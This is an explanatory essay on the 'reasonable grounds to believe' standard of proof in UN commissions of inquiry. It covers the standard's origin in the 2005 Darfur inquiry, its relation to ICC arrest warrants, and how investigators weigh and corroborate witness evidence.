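# The "Reasonable Grounds to Believe" Standard in UN Commissions of Inquiry

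## What UN commissions of inquiry do and what "reasonable grounds to believe" means

A United Nations commission of inquiry is a temporary body of independent experts that investigates alleged violations of international law, usually in a war or under a repressive government, and reports to the UN organ that created it. Some of these bodies are called "fact-finding missions", but there is no firm legal difference between the two. A commission is not a court and does not convict anyone. It usually states its conclusions on "reasonable grounds to believe". This is a standard of proof, meaning how sure a fact-finder must be before stating something as found, and it is well below the standard for a criminal conviction. Governments, prosecutors and judges nonetheless use commission reports, some of which contain findings as grave as genocide, so it matters how much certainty "reasonable grounds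 to believe" expresses.

### Creation, members and mandate

The Security Council, the General Assembly, the Secretary-General and the High Commissioner for Human Rights have all set up inquiries. Most now come from the Human Rights Council, whose 47 member states are elected by the General Assembly and decide by majority vote. No member has a veto, so a government can be investigated against its will. Myanmar opposed the inquiry that the Council created in 2017 and kept its members out, so they worked from outside the country. Harwood (2018), in *Navigating between principle and pragmatism*, counted more than thirty UN inquiries into atrocities. The UN human rights office (OHCHR), which supplies most inquiries with staff, put the number it had supported or sent since 1992 at close to 50 in its manual, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015). That larger figure includes missions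 that the office's own staff carried out. The High Commissioner can launch these missions without any state's permission, as the International Peace Institute, a research organisation, explained in a 2017 profile of them. When Uzbekistan was closed to investigators in 2005, the High Commissioner sent them to neighbouring Kyrgyzstan.

Most commissions have three or five members, an odd number so that a vote can settle a disagreement. Members tend to be judges, law professors, diplomats or human rights specialists, and most serve without a salary. The president of the Human Rights Council usually chooses the members of the Council's inquiries after hearing from states, non-governmental organisations and OHCHR. Candidates must disclose past publications, political ties and financial interests that bear on the country, and on appointment they promise to take no instructions from any government.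 A secretariat of investigators, lawyers and analysts supports the members, with forensic or military experts when needed.

The mandate is the text, normally part of a resolution, that sets the commission's task. It can be very narrow. In 2004, the Secretary-General asked a commission to examine alleged violations connected with a single planned march in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire. A mandate can also cover a whole country for years. OHCHR found that commissions understand their job in much the same way whatever the mandate's wording. They establish facts, assess them against the law, conclude whether violations occurred and, where possible, who was responsible, and make recommendations.

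States write the mandates, and politics influences them. In 2006 the Human Rights Council told its commission on Lebanon to investigate only Israel's actions. The commissioners thought they had to take the conduct of Israel's opponent, Hezbollah, into account, but concluded that investigating its actions inside Israel would usurp the Council's powers. Deadlines can also be tight. In 2011 a commission on Côte d'Ivoire had about six weeks to investigate and write its final report.

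Commissioners have room to interpret their mandates. Harwood compares the mandating bodies to architects and the commissions to engineers of their own roles. The 2011 mandates for Libya and Syria mentioned only human rights law, which protects people against abuse by those who govern them. Both commissions added international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, once the fighting in each country had become a civil war.

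Many mandates also ask about accountability, and this brings in three international crimes:

- Genocide is killing members of a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, or harming the group in certain other ways that the 1948 Genocide Convention lists, with intent to destroy the group, in whole or in part, as such.
- Murder, torture, rape, deportation and similar acts are crimes against humanity when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population.
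- War crimes are serious breaches of the law of armed conflict, such as deliberately attacking civilians or killing prisoners.

The burning of one village could fall under any of the three. To tell which, an investigator has to know what else was happening at the time and, for genocide, what the people responsible were trying to achieve.

### What a commission lacks

A criminal court can compel witnesses to appear, and lawyers for each side can question the other side's witnesses. A UN commission cannot compel anyone to appear, although Harwood notes that an inquiry under domestic law may have coercive powers, depending on the legal system. OHCHR's model rules let a UN commission "request and receive" information, but a government can decline to send any. A commission may work inside a country only if the government consents. If it refuses, investigators interview refugees across the border,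 study official statements and public material, and invite witnesses to testify abroad. OHCHR observes that such refusals have not stopped commissions from reaching conclusions. But a government that stays away also withholds its documents, its officers and its version of events, which affects the evidence behind those conclusions.

Witnesses are not cross-examined. Investigators can press them on gaps and contradictions, but usually do so in confidence, and nobody acting for the accused side hears the account or can challenge it. Commissions have occasionally held public hearings, as the inquiries on Gaza in 2009 and North Korea in 2013 did. These hearings were informal, and participation was voluntary.

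No one conducts a defence before a commission either. Under UN principles on impunity, which OHCHR cites, a commission should let people respond before it names them as perpetrators. Most commissions have named no one publicly. As of 2015, OHCHR knew of only two exceptions, the inquiries on Timor-Leste in 2006 and Guinea in 2009. The other commissions that identified individuals gave a confidential list of names to the Secretary-General or the High Commissioner.

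The reports have no direct legal effect. Governments do not have to carry out the recommendations, and courts do not have to accept the findings. This is partly why commissions do not try to prove their findings to the standard of a criminal trial.

### The ladder of standards

Lawyers arrange standards of proof in rising order. Reasonable suspicion, at the bottom, needs some concrete ground for thinking that a thing may have happened. Reasonable grounds to believe comes next. Above it stands the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil lawsuits, which a claim meets when it is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable; some courts ask for it when a civil case involves a serious accusation such as fraud. Beyond reasonable doubt is the standard for a criminal conviction. (The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between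 states, has its own demanding formula for charges such as genocide: fully conclusive evidence.)

OHCHR quotes the definition of "reasonable grounds" that the commission on North Korea used. The commission needed a "reliable body of information", consistent with other material, on which "a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person would have reason to believe" that the incident or pattern of conduct had occurred. Such a person is careful but not unusually sceptical.

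OHCHR advises each commission to choose its own standard of proof and to explain the choice in its report. The mission on Israel's 2010 interception of a Gaza-bound aid flotilla used what OHCHR classifies as the balance of probabilities, and the commission on Libya used the same standard in its 2012 report. Practice has since converged on reasonable grounds. *Report on Digitally Derived Evidence Used in UN Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions* (Ali, de La Bourdonnaye and colleagues, 2020) found that standard in every report it examined. It covered only reports from 2015 to 2020 that drew on digital material such as videos and satellite images, but the reports on Burundi, South Sudan and the Palestinian territory in that sample describe the standard as the consistent practice of UN fact-finding bodies.

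The "reasonable grounds to believe" standard has no official percentage, and its wording does not imply one. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50 per cent, but scholars disagree about whether reasonable grounds lies below 50 per cent or close to it.

This is partly because the wording of the standard varies. The North Korea commission asked whether a prudent person would *have reason to believe*. Ali and colleagues, describing a 2016 investigation on Libya, write of information that would *lead* such a person to believe. These are different tests. A detective can have reason to believe that the butler did it and also that the gardener did it, even when only one of them can be guilty. At least one of those suspicions then has a probability of 50% or less. But someone who believes that the butler did it normally thinks it more likely than not.

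UN practice gives some support to the lower reading. OHCHR mentions reasonable grounds together with reasonable suspicion, and treats the balance of probabilities as a separate standard. The first two are hard to tell apart in the reports OHCHR quotes. A UN survey of crimes in the Democratic Republic of the Congo defined reasonable suspicion as reliable material, consistent with other verified circumstances, tending to show that an event happened. The commission on Syria defined reasonable grounds in almost the same terms.

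Canadian law also uses the phrase, and people there have interpreted it in two ways. In a 2018 judgment excerpted in Alexi's *What is the test for reasonable grounds to believe*, the Supreme Court of British Columbia placed the standard above mere suspicion and below the balance of probabilities. It followed the case of Léon Mugesera, a Rwandan politician whom Canada sought to deport for inciting genocide. A speaker in Canada's parliament took the phrase to mean "more probable than not" (openparliament.ca, 2007). The court is the better authority, but neither binds a UN commission.

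The way commissions work supports the higher reading. Whatever standard they adopt, they are supposed to look for corroboration, meaning support for an account from a source that does not depend on the first one. An account with good independent support and no serious competing account will often be more likely true than not. The evidence behind a finding may therefore be far above the minimum or just over it, and readers cannot tell which from the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" alone.

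### A village burned at night

Suppose that a village burns one night during a civil war. The army blames insurgents, and investigators want to know whether soldiers did it.

A man who fled a village tells an aid worker that soldiers set fire to the houses. He was there, his account is coherent, and nothing contradicts it. This is reasonable suspicion in the ordinary police sense, which justifies investigating further.

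Investigators find two more survivors in another refugee camp, who have had no contact with the first man. In separate interviews, they give the same date, describe trucks coming up the same road and remember the same shoulder badge. Satellite images show the houses standing on Monday and burned by Wednesday. A prudent person now has reason to believe that soldiers burned the village, and a commission could state this as a finding, although nobody has yet closely examined the army's claim about the insurgents.

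On the balance of probabilities, the commissioners would have to decide whether soldiers or insurgents were more likely to be responsible. An army press release places a unit with that badge in the district on the night of the fire, and the nearest known insurgents were two days' walk away, so soldiers are clearly the likelier culprits. If insurgents had been camped nearby in captured uniforms, they could have been the likelier culprits, and a finding against the soldiers that was fair on reasonable grounds might have failed the balance of probabilities test.

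The "clear and convincing evidence" standard would require stronger evidence. Suppose a phone video shows men in that uniform holding torches to the roofs, and specialists match its skyline to the village. A deserter from the unit also describes the order to burn the village. Very little evidence would then support the claim that insurgents were responsible.

A criminal trial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person is guilty, such as a colonel accused of ordering a crime. A deserter who has implicated the colonel repeats his account under oath, and the colonel's lawyer questions him about an old grudge and the asylum he hopes to obtain. Prosecutors produce the unit's radio log and show who has held it since the night in question. The judges convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable explanation consistent with the colonel's innocence.

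The standard of proof applies separately to each part of a finding. Satellite images may show beyond doubt that a village burned, while the evidence of who burned it provides only reasonable grounds and their purpose remains unresolved. If a commission writes that it has reasonable grounds to believe that soldiers burned the village as part of a genocide, it presents the fire, the soldiers' responsibility and their intent with the same level of certainty, even though the evidence may be much stronger for some than for others.

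### The same words in an arrest warrant

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, in limited circumstances, the crime of aggression. Under Article 58 of the Rome Statute, the Court's founding treaty, judges issue an arrest warrant if they find "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction, and if arrest appears necessary, for instance to bring the suspect to trial or to stop the crimes from continuing. To send the case to trial, judges must later find "substantial grounds to believe" that the person committed the crimes charged. To convict, they must be convinced of guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

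The Court clarified how much proof the first of these steps requires in the case against Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. In 2009 its judges issued a warrant for his arrest but left out genocide, because the prosecutor had not shown that genocidal intent was the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. The appeals judges reversed that part of the decision in 2010. They held that this test amounted to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, which was too much at the warrant stage. A second warrant, for genocide, followed within months. Reasonable grounds can therefore exist even when genocidal intent is only one of several reasonable conclusions from the evidence.

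The shared wording makes commission reports convenient for prosecutors because it shows that a commission has applied a test resembling the one for a warrant, but the reports still aren't ready to use as evidence. The International Peace Institute points out that the High Commissioner's missions do not follow procedures suited to criminal proceedings, and that prosecutors can use their material as leads.

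A warrant under Article 58 opens a process in which the suspect gets a lawyer and the evidence must meet two higher standards, and some cases fail along the way. A commission has no later stage of its own, so its finding on reasonable grounds may be the last thing it publishes on the matter. A newspaper reader who sees that "the UN has found genocide" can easily mistake that finding for a verdict. Commissions also often make findings about incidents, patterns of conduct, armies or states, whereas Article 58 concerns a particular person's crimes.

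### Referral and the veto

The ICC can generally deal only with crimes committed on the territory of its member states, crimes committed by their nationals, and situations in which another state accepts its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can also refer atrocities outside those limits to the Court. Commissions often recommend such a referral, and the Human Rights Council can urge one, but only the Security Council can make it.

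The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that serve two-year terms. A referral to the ICC needs nine votes in favour and no veto, which is a vote against by a permanent member. An abstention is not a veto, so the first referral, on the Darfur region of Sudan in 2005, passed with eleven votes even though China and the United States were among the four members that abstained. Of the permanent members, only France and the United Kingdom have joined the ICC. The other three can still block a referral of their own conduct or an ally's, however strong the evidence that a commission has gathered.

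## The Darfur inquiry and how the standard was adopted

Much of the wording of the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard comes from an inquiry into Darfur, a region of western Sudan where government forces and allied militias, the Janjaweed, were fighting two rebel movements. The inquiry ran from October 2004 to January 2005. Its members chose a low standard of proof for the narrow purpose of deciding whose names to give to a prosecutor. Later commissions used similar wording in findings about massacres, armies and governments.

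### Three months and thirteen experts

On 9 September 2004 US Secretary of State Colin Powell told a Senate committee that Sudan's government and the Janjaweed had committed genocide in Darfur. Nine days later the Security Council asked the Secretary-General to set up a commission of inquiry. According to the United Nations' *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur to the Secretary-General* (2005), the commission had to investigate reports of violations by all sides, determine whether acts of genocide had occurred, identify the perpetrators and suggest ways of holding them accountable.

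The commission's five members came from Italy, Egypt, Pakistan, South Africa and Ghana. Their chair, Antonio Cassese, was an Italian law professor who had been the first president of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried people for crimes in the Balkan wars of the 1990s. The commission drew much of its thinking about proof from that tribunal's rules and judgments.

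The Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind states, so Sudan had a duty to cooperate. The commission could not enforce that duty. It could not summon witnesses, order searches, seize documents or ask a judge for an arrest warrant. It had three months, and its budget covered only 13 investigators, forensic experts and military analysts. By UN estimates, 1.65 million people in Darfur had fled their homes, and more than 200,000 others had crossed into Chad.

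The commissioners visited Sudan twice and met ministers, rebels, tribal leaders, prisoners and displaced people. Their investigators stayed in Darfur from November to January.

### A test for naming suspects

The commission had the most trouble identifying perpetrators, and its members discussed how much proof they needed for this task. Because their powers were limited, they ruled out both proof beyond reasonable doubt and a prima facie case, the threshold at which the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges confirmed an indictment.

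The Darfur commission decided to require a "reliable body of material consistent with other verified circumstances" suggesting that a person "may reasonably be suspected" of involvement in a crime. The material did not have to show that the person was guilty, or even that guilt was likely. Suppose that several refugees, interviewed separately, name the same militia leader as present at a raid, and investigators have confirmed that the raid took place. The commission could reasonably suspect him, even if nobody has yet asked him whether he has an alibi.

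In a footnote, the commissioners called this standard "even lower" than the one in a tribunal rule on provisional detention. Under that rule, a judge could have a suspect held on reliable and consistent material tending to show that he "may have committed a crime". The Darfur test required only material tending to show that suspicion of some involvement was reasonable.

The phrase "reasonable grounds" also appears in the footnotes, but there the commissioners used it to explain the prima facie case, which they had just decided they could not establish. They quoted Judge Rustam Sidhwa of the Yugoslavia tribunal, who had reviewed the indictment of Ivica Rajić, a Bosnian Croat commander, in 1995. In Sidhwa's view, a prosecutor had reasonable grounds if the facts would justify "a reasonable or ordinarily prudent man" in believing that the suspect had committed a crime. The prosecutor did not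 have to double-check every piece of evidence or have conclusive evidence. Gabrielle Kirk McDonald, another of the tribunal's judges, had asked for a stronger case, one that was credible and would be enough to convict if the defence did not contradict it.

The Darfur commission used the standard now called reasonable suspicion. It treated reasonable grounds to believe, at least as Sidhwa defined it, as a higher standard than it could meet.

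The commission used a low standard of proof and kept the names of its suspects secret. It put 51 names in a sealed file for the Secretary-General to keep until a prosecutor could take it, and sent its evidence separately to the High Commissioner for Human Rights. It gave three reasons for not publishing the names: the suspects' right to due process, its own lack of investigative and prosecutorial powers, and the danger to witnesses. The list included government officials, militia members, rebels and some foreign army officers. The commission described them as likely suspects and left any judgment of guilt to a court.

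### The finding on genocide

The commission set no such threshold for its work on violations and genocide. It wrote only that it had "adopted an approach proper to a judicial body" when classifying the facts legally. The strength of its language varied with the evidence. It called the mass displacement and the destruction of villages "irrefutable facts". It found that government forces and the Janjaweed had killed civilians, tortured, raped, pillaged and driven people out on a widespread and systematic basis, which might amount to crimes against humanity. It found "credible evidence" of murder and pillage by the rebels, but no systematic or widespread pattern.

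The commission concluded that the government "has not pursued a policy of genocide". It accepted that two elements of the crime were arguably present: the killings and other prohibited acts, and a protected group as the target. But it wrote that genocidal intent "appears to be missing", at least among the central authorities. Those who planned the attacks seemed to want to drive people from their homes, mainly to fight the insurgency. Individual officials might still have acted with genocidal intent, but the commission left that question to a court. It added that the crimes it had found might be no less serious than genocide.

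Five years later, ICC judges found reasonable grounds to believe that President al-Bashir had committed genocide. The two conclusions may not conflict, because the judges had different evidence and their test could be met even if genocidal intent was only one of several reasonable explanations. The commission seems to have looked for the best explanation of the attacks, and thought counter-insurgency was a better one than an intent to destroy the victims as a group. If it had asked only whether there was a reasonable suspicion of genocide, it might have reached a different conclusion.

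The commission's conclusion is also stronger than its reasoning supports. If intent "appears to be missing", the commission did not find a genocidal policy, which is weaker than finding that there was none. This gap matters more under a low standard of proof, which lets investigators state on fairly modest evidence that something happened but gives them no comparable licence to state that it did not. UN News' *UN commission finds Sudanese Government responsible for crimes in Darfur* repeated the unqualified conclusion that the government had pursued no policy of genocide.

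### How the wording spread

The next commission to use the Darfur test was a UN commission on Timor-Leste, which adopted it almost word for word in 2006. It called the test "reasonable suspicion" and also applied it to people who might have been involved in crimes. The Darfur commission had kept its suspects' names secret, which limited the harm of a mistaken suspicion, but the Timor-Leste commission published the names of its suspects.

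The UN's 2010 survey, or "mapping", of crimes in the Democratic Republic of the Congo kept the Darfur wording but applied it to whether an event had happened rather than to who was responsible. This is often easier to establish, because a massacre can leave graves and hundreds of witnesses even when it is unknown who ordered it.

The list of contributors in a handbook by HPCR (2015), a Harvard research programme on humanitarian policy, shows that some of the same people worked on several of these inquiries. Luc Côté was executive director of both the Timor-Leste commission and the Congo mapping. Paulo Sérgio Pinheiro chaired the Timor-Leste commission and later the one on Syria, which used similar wording. Hina Jilani, a member of the Darfur commission, joined the 2009 mission on Gaza. It is plausible that they carried the wording from one inquiry to the next, but the overlap doesn't prove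 it.

For about a decade after Darfur, practice was untidy:

| Inquiry | Report | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Darfur | 2005 | Reasonable suspicion, for identifying suspects |
| Timor-Leste | 2006 | Reasonable suspicion, for identifying suspects |
| Georgia (a European Union inquiry) | 2009 | None stated |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, mapping | 2010 | Reasonable suspicion, for events |
| Gaza aid flotilla (Human Rights Council) | 2010 | Facts established "to its satisfaction" |
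| Libya, second report | 2012 | Balance of probabilities |
| North Korea | 2014 | Reasonable grounds |

The classification of missions by standard is open to dispute. OHCHR counts the flotilla mission under the balance of probabilities, whereas HPCR treats the mission's wording as an ad hoc formula that leaves the level of certainty unclear. HPCR studied fifteen missions in depth, chosen from a database of more than fifty, and concluded that practitioners tended to use the named standards interchangeably, so that one mission's "reasonable grounds" could be indistinguishable from another's "balance of probabilities". Aksenova and Bergsmo (2015), in *Defining the Purposes, Mandates and Outcomes of Fact-Finding Commissions*, add that missions often did not explain their standard at all.

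Experts also disagreed about which standard of proof commissions should use. By December 2011, the Human Rights Council had created eleven inquiries and missions in little more than five years. That month, academics, diplomats and officials, several of whom had worked on inquiries, met at a conference in Geneva. According to *The UN Human Rights Council*, the Geneva Academy's summary of the discussion, commissions should start from the balance of probabilities, a higher standard than any the Darfur commission had thought feasible.

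Several efforts to make fact-finding more consistent followed. The Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of humanitarian law and human rights, surveyed the practice of UN missions, regional bodies and non-governmental organisations in its *Standards of Proof in Fact Finding* project. M. Cherif Bassiouni, who had served on the Libya commission, and Christina Abraham edited the *Siracusa Guidelines* (2013), which set out rules and principles for many kinds of fact-finding bodies. OHCHR's 2015 manual left the choice of standard to each commission.

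No UN organ ordered commissions to use the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard, but they converged on it, probably in part for practical reasons. OHCHR staff can carry a tried method from one inquiry to the next, and the phrase matches the test for an ICC arrest warrant.

The version of the standard that prevailed combines two older ones. In the North Korea commission's wording, the "reliable body of information", consistent with other material, resembles the Darfur test, and the "reasonable and ordinarily prudent person" resembles Sidhwa's account of the threshold that the Darfur commission had declined to use.

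### The argument for a low standard

The Darfur commissioners justified their choice of standard by citing the limits on their powers. The fuller argument for a low standard has four premises, which are not equally strong: a commission cannot compel evidence, it puts nobody on trial, it has little time, and its purpose is to prompt investigation rather than to convict.

A commission that cannot search offices or summon officers will seldom gather enough evidence to satisfy a criminal court. This alone is a reason to make fewer findings, not to make them on less evidence. The case for a lower standard also depends on the claim that a high one would reward obstruction, because a government could avoid adverse findings by closing its borders and withholding its files. This matters most for the Human Rights Council's inquiries, since participants at the Geneva conference observed that commissions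 under Chapter VII were more likely to get into a country and secure its cooperation.

Proof beyond reasonable doubt protects defendants from wrongful conviction, so the absence of an accused is a good reason to drop it. The conference took this view, and Aksenova and Bergsmo note that commissions often establish patterns of violations rather than the conduct of individuals. But the absence of an accused does not justify going below the balance of probabilities, which civil courts use even though their judgments do not send people to prison. Without an accused, there is also no defence lawyer to expose a lying or mistaken witness.

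According to the Geneva Academy summary, the less time a commission has, the less rigorously it can test the facts, and the lower the standard it may have to use. This is persuasive for the Darfur inquiry, which had three months and 13 experts, but less so for commissions that the Human Rights Council renews year after year.

Most of the weight therefore falls on the purpose of the findings. If a finding only leads someone with greater powers to investigate, a mistaken one costs fairly little, because the later investigation can correct it. Missing a real atrocity may mean that nobody investigates and the killing continues. Elementary decision theory shows how this bears on the standard. Let *p* be the probability that an allegation is true, *H* the harm of wrongly making a finding and *M* the harm of wrongly withholding one. Making the finding has the lower expected harm when

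(1 − *p*) × *H* < *p* × *M*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*).

If withholding a true finding is three times as harmful as making a false one, a commission should make the finding once its probability passes 25 per cent, or 75 per cent if the harms are reversed. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula shows that the right standard depends on what people will do with the finding. For a name in a sealed file that only a prosecutor will read, the standard should be near 25 per cent.

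### The argument for a higher one

Critics of a low standard can accept this reasoning and still object, because most findings are made public rather than kept in a sealed file. The UN's own news service announced in a headline that the Darfur commission had found Sudan's government "responsible for crimes", which a reader would reasonably take for a verdict. The headline was accurate, since the commission had written that the government and the Janjaweed were responsible for serious violations "amounting to crimes under international law". Aksenova and Bergsmo urge caution when commissions go beyond facts to legal conclusions, and think applying the law to facts is often more of a problem than explaining the law.

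The Darfur commission clearly explained its standard for suspects in both its summary and its main text, but the explanation did not cover the findings that made the news. Commissions are usually advised to explain their standard prominently, and HPCR argues that doing so distinguishes a report's conclusions from those of a court. It certainly helps lawyers and diplomats, who read the chapter on methods.

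Harm to reputations is a stronger reason for a higher standard when a commission names people. The Geneva conference proposed "clear and convincing" evidence for public naming, to protect those named and to avoid accusations of politicising an issue. Commissions have mostly dealt with the problem by withholding names. This works well for a lieutenant in a large army, but less well for a head of state or the commander of a small unit, whom a finding about "the leadership" or "the battalion" can identify without a name.

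The low standard also raises a question of fairness to states, because other governments may impose sanctions or cut off aid based on a commission's findings, and the state can't appeal. A defender of the standard can answer that a state controls most of the evidence about its own forces and has every opportunity to produce it. That answer is fair when a government has refused to cooperate, but weaker when a rebel group holds the missing evidence or when the government is told too little about an allegation to respond to it.

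Participants at the Geneva conference considered whether a grave allegation, such as torture, should require a higher standard because the accusation is so serious, or a lower one because so much is at stake for the victims. They saw merit in both views and reached no conclusion. In the formula, a graver allegation raises both *H* and *M*, and the standard should rise only if *H* rises proportionally more.

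Commissions use the same low standard to decide whether to investigate and to state publicly that a government committed a particular crime, but on balance it is better suited to the decision to investigate.

### Graded findings

A commission could also use several thresholds and tell readers which one each finding meets. The best-known example predates the Darfur inquiry. After El Salvador's civil war, a UN-backed Truth Commission with three foreign members investigated the worst violence of the previous twelve years. Its 1993 report, *From Madness to Hope*, graded the evidence for each finding as "overwhelming" (conclusive or highly convincing), "substantial" (very solid) or "sufficient" (more evidence supported the finding than contradicted it). The commission made no finding when the evidence was weaker than "sufficient".

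Readers could therefore see differences in the strength of the evidence that a single standard would not show. The commission found full proof that soldiers had massacred the villagers of El Mozote in 1981. It found "sufficient" evidence for killings in nearby settlements at about the same time, and "substantial" evidence that Colonel René Emilio Ponce, who later became defence minister, had ordered the murder of the Jesuit priest Ignacio Ellacuría in 1989.

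The lowest of the Salvadoran commission's three grades was roughly the balance of probabilities, so the commission required stronger evidence for its weakest findings than the Darfur commission did for listing someone as a suspect. The Salvadoran commission also published more than 40 names. The higher threshold made sense because the commissioners had little faith in the country's courts and could not expect trials to correct their mistakes. El Salvador's legislature passed an amnesty five days after the report came out.

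The Geneva conference discussed a similar idea for UN commissions, a sliding scale with "overwhelming probability" at the top. The Darfur commission could have used such a scale to place the destruction of the villages in the highest grade, the government's part in the attacks lower, and a policy of genocide among the questions on which the evidence was insufficient. Readers would then have known that the commission was surer of some conclusions than of others, and could not have mistaken the absence of a finding on genocide for an acquittal.

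Grading evidence has drawbacks. Different investigators may grade similar evidence differently, and newspapers can omit the grade, just as they can omit the words "reasonable grounds". A hostile government can quote the weakest grade as an admission that the commission was unsure. Most UN commissions have kept a single threshold and used wording to express finer differences in certainty. For instance, the inquiry into the 2010 violence in southern Kyrgyzstan could not determine what device had started certain fires, but wrote that a Molotov cocktail was unlikely to have caused the most intense burning.

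## How investigators check sources and word their findings

Whatever threshold a commission adopts, its investigators must decide whether they can rely on each witness, document or video. OHCHR's manual describes the usual routine for doing this. An invented case can illustrate it. A refugee charity reports that soldiers shot about twenty prisoners at a disused brickworks in March, and the government replies that it never held anyone there.

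### From a lead to an interview

A commission cannot investigate every report it receives, so it sets priorities. It may favour grave incidents, those whose witnesses it can reach, and those that illustrate a wider pattern. This is sensible when time is short, but it means the cases in a final report are not a random sample of what happened in the country.

Suppose the commission decides to investigate the shooting at the brickworks. An investigator gives the charity's report a number and records when it arrived, who supplied it and who received it. The report is only a lead at this stage, because nobody at the charity saw the shooting.

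UN missions distinguish first-hand (or "primary") sources from second-hand ones. According to Ali and colleagues, first-hand material includes confidential interviews with witnesses, investigators' own observations and a government's public admissions. Second-hand material includes testimony about what somebody else saw, information from non-governmental organisations and public reports describing general patterns. Second-hand material can support a first-hand source, but a mission cannot reach reasonable grounds to believe about an incident from second-hand material alone.

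Commissions treat reports by campaign groups and the press mainly as leads or supporting evidence. Even if the interviews were careful, a commission that reads only the published version cannot question the witnesses or tell whether two articles rely on the same person. A campaign group may also have chosen its cases to support a cause. Its contacts and notes can be more useful than its report. The mission on Myanmar, for example, checked videos against organisations' raw data.

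In the illustration, the charity introduces investigators to a survivor, a bricklayer. The investigators also look for witnesses in a camp where the charity does not work, because people who were introduced by the same organisation may know each other.

An investigator explains to the bricklayer what the commission does, how far it can protect him and who might see his account. His consent has to be specific. For example, he might let the commission publish his account without his name and pass it to the International Criminal Court, but refuse to let the local authorities see it. The commission should not share his account without his consent, and it may withhold the account even if he consents when sharing it would put him in danger. Leaving out his name may not protect him, because if only one prisoner escaped, a report that describes the escape identifies him.

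Investigators interview witnesses in private, because people who hear one another may adjust their accounts or keep quiet. OHCHR advises interviewers to let witnesses tell the story in their own words before asking specific questions, and to ask how they know each detail. A witness may have seen soldiers line men up, but only heard the shots and learned the number of dead from a cousin. The interviewer can also ask the same question in different ways, have the witness sketch the scene and ask who else was there. Investigators rarely get a second interview, so they may be unable to fill in details they missed in the first.

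### Rating the source and the account

The investigator then judges how reliable the source is and, separately, how credible the information is. In OHCHR's sample form for a leaked report on prison conditions, the source, an official of the prison staff's union, gets a medium rating because the official has access to confidential material but may be biased. The document seems authentic but may need further corroboration.

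An investigator who does not judge the source and the information separately may accept a rumour because a trusted village priest passed it on in good faith, or reject an accurate list of guards because it came from a distrusted deserter. Even suspected perpetrators can provide useful information, although OHCHR warns that they may also try to mislead investigators. The commission on Libya interviewed detained senior officials of Muammar Gaddafi's fallen government, and some of them corroborated victims' accounts.

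A contradiction does not prove that a witness is lying. A traumatised witness may be inconsistent or hesitant. If a site no longer fits a witness's description, someone may have put up a building or cut down trees since. OHCHR tells investigators to go back to the witness and ask about the contradiction.

### What a second witness adds

OHCHR asks investigators to aim for two further independent, reliable sources to support any piece of information. One further source can be enough if the original source is first-hand and reliable. That further source can be the investigator's own observation, such as seeing scars that fit an account of torture.

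The victim is often the only witness to torture or sexual violence. Investigators compare the victim's details with what they know about the place, the suspected perpetrators and their methods, and look for similar incidents. This is reasonable but can become circular. If a commission accepts ten accounts because each fits a pattern made up of only those ten accounts, no evidence outside the group supports any of them.

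How much a further witness adds depends on independence, and a calculation with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose that before hearing any witness, an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shooting at the brickworks happened. The odds are then 3 to 7. Suppose also that an account like the bricklayer's is four times likelier if the shooting happened than if it did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is

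new odds = old odds × (chance of this account if the event happened ÷ chance of it if the event did not happen).

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No witnesses yet | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| The bricklayer | 12 to 7 | 63% |
| The bricklayer and an independent witness | 48 to 7 | 87% |
| The bricklayer and someone who repeats his story | 12 to 7 | 63% |

A person who only repeats the bricklayer's story would do so whether or not it was true, so the repetition does not change the odds. Even if ten people repeat the story, the probability that it is true stays at 63%. An investigator who mistook them for ten independent witnesses would put the probability above 99.99%.

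The result also depends on the starting probability. If the investigator had begun at 5%, perhaps because the army unit was supposed to be far away, the same two independent accounts would raise the probability only to about 46%. A rule about the number of sources therefore does not guarantee any particular probability. Commissions do not publish calculations like this one, and nobody could measure the "four times" precisely.

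### How witnesses can mislead a careful investigator

Rumours spread easily in a refugee camp, and after some weeks a man may say he saw something that he only heard about from a neighbour, without meaning to deceive anyone. Investigators can ask how he knows and look for details that have not circulated. In the illustration, a woman who lived across the road from the brickworks remembers the lorries and a power cut that night. She has never met the bricklayer, and the power company's records confirm the cut.

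One side in a conflict may also coach witnesses. Witnesses who use identical phrases, or who are fluent about the crime but vague about the hours around it, may have been coached. These signs are weak, since an honest witness who has told the story many times can also sound rehearsed. Comparing the testimony with records that the coach could not have seen is a better test.

By the time UN investigators arrive, many witnesses have already told their story, perhaps to aid workers, journalists and human rights groups. Each interviewer can suggest a detail that the witness later remembers as real, and each interview produces another account that a defence lawyer can compare with the others. Investigators should therefore ask about earlier interviews and try to obtain the earliest record. Accounts can also change for other reasons, as the disputed testimony about North Korea's prison camps shows.

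Selection bias is harder to correct. Eritrea's government complained that most allegations in a UN inquiry came from 550 anonymous refugees and others abroad, who did not represent Eritreans. Harwood points out that the government had itself barred the inquiry from the country. That weakens the government's defence, but the statistical objection still holds. People who flee are more likely than others to have suffered abuse, while the dead and the imprisoned cannot testify. Refugees' testimony can establish that a massacre took place, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common massacres were.

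The time investigators have also affects what people tell them. The commission on the Central African Republic met 198 victims in six refugee camps in four days, and could not investigate sexual violence there because it had no time to build trust. A lack of testimony about a crime may therefore be weak evidence that it did not happen.

### Videos, documents and satellite images

Digital material does not depend on memory, but it has its own weaknesses. Suppose a short video posted online shows men kneeling beside a kiln and stops as soldiers raise their rifles. Investigators need to know whether the video is genuine and whether it shows this brickworks in March.

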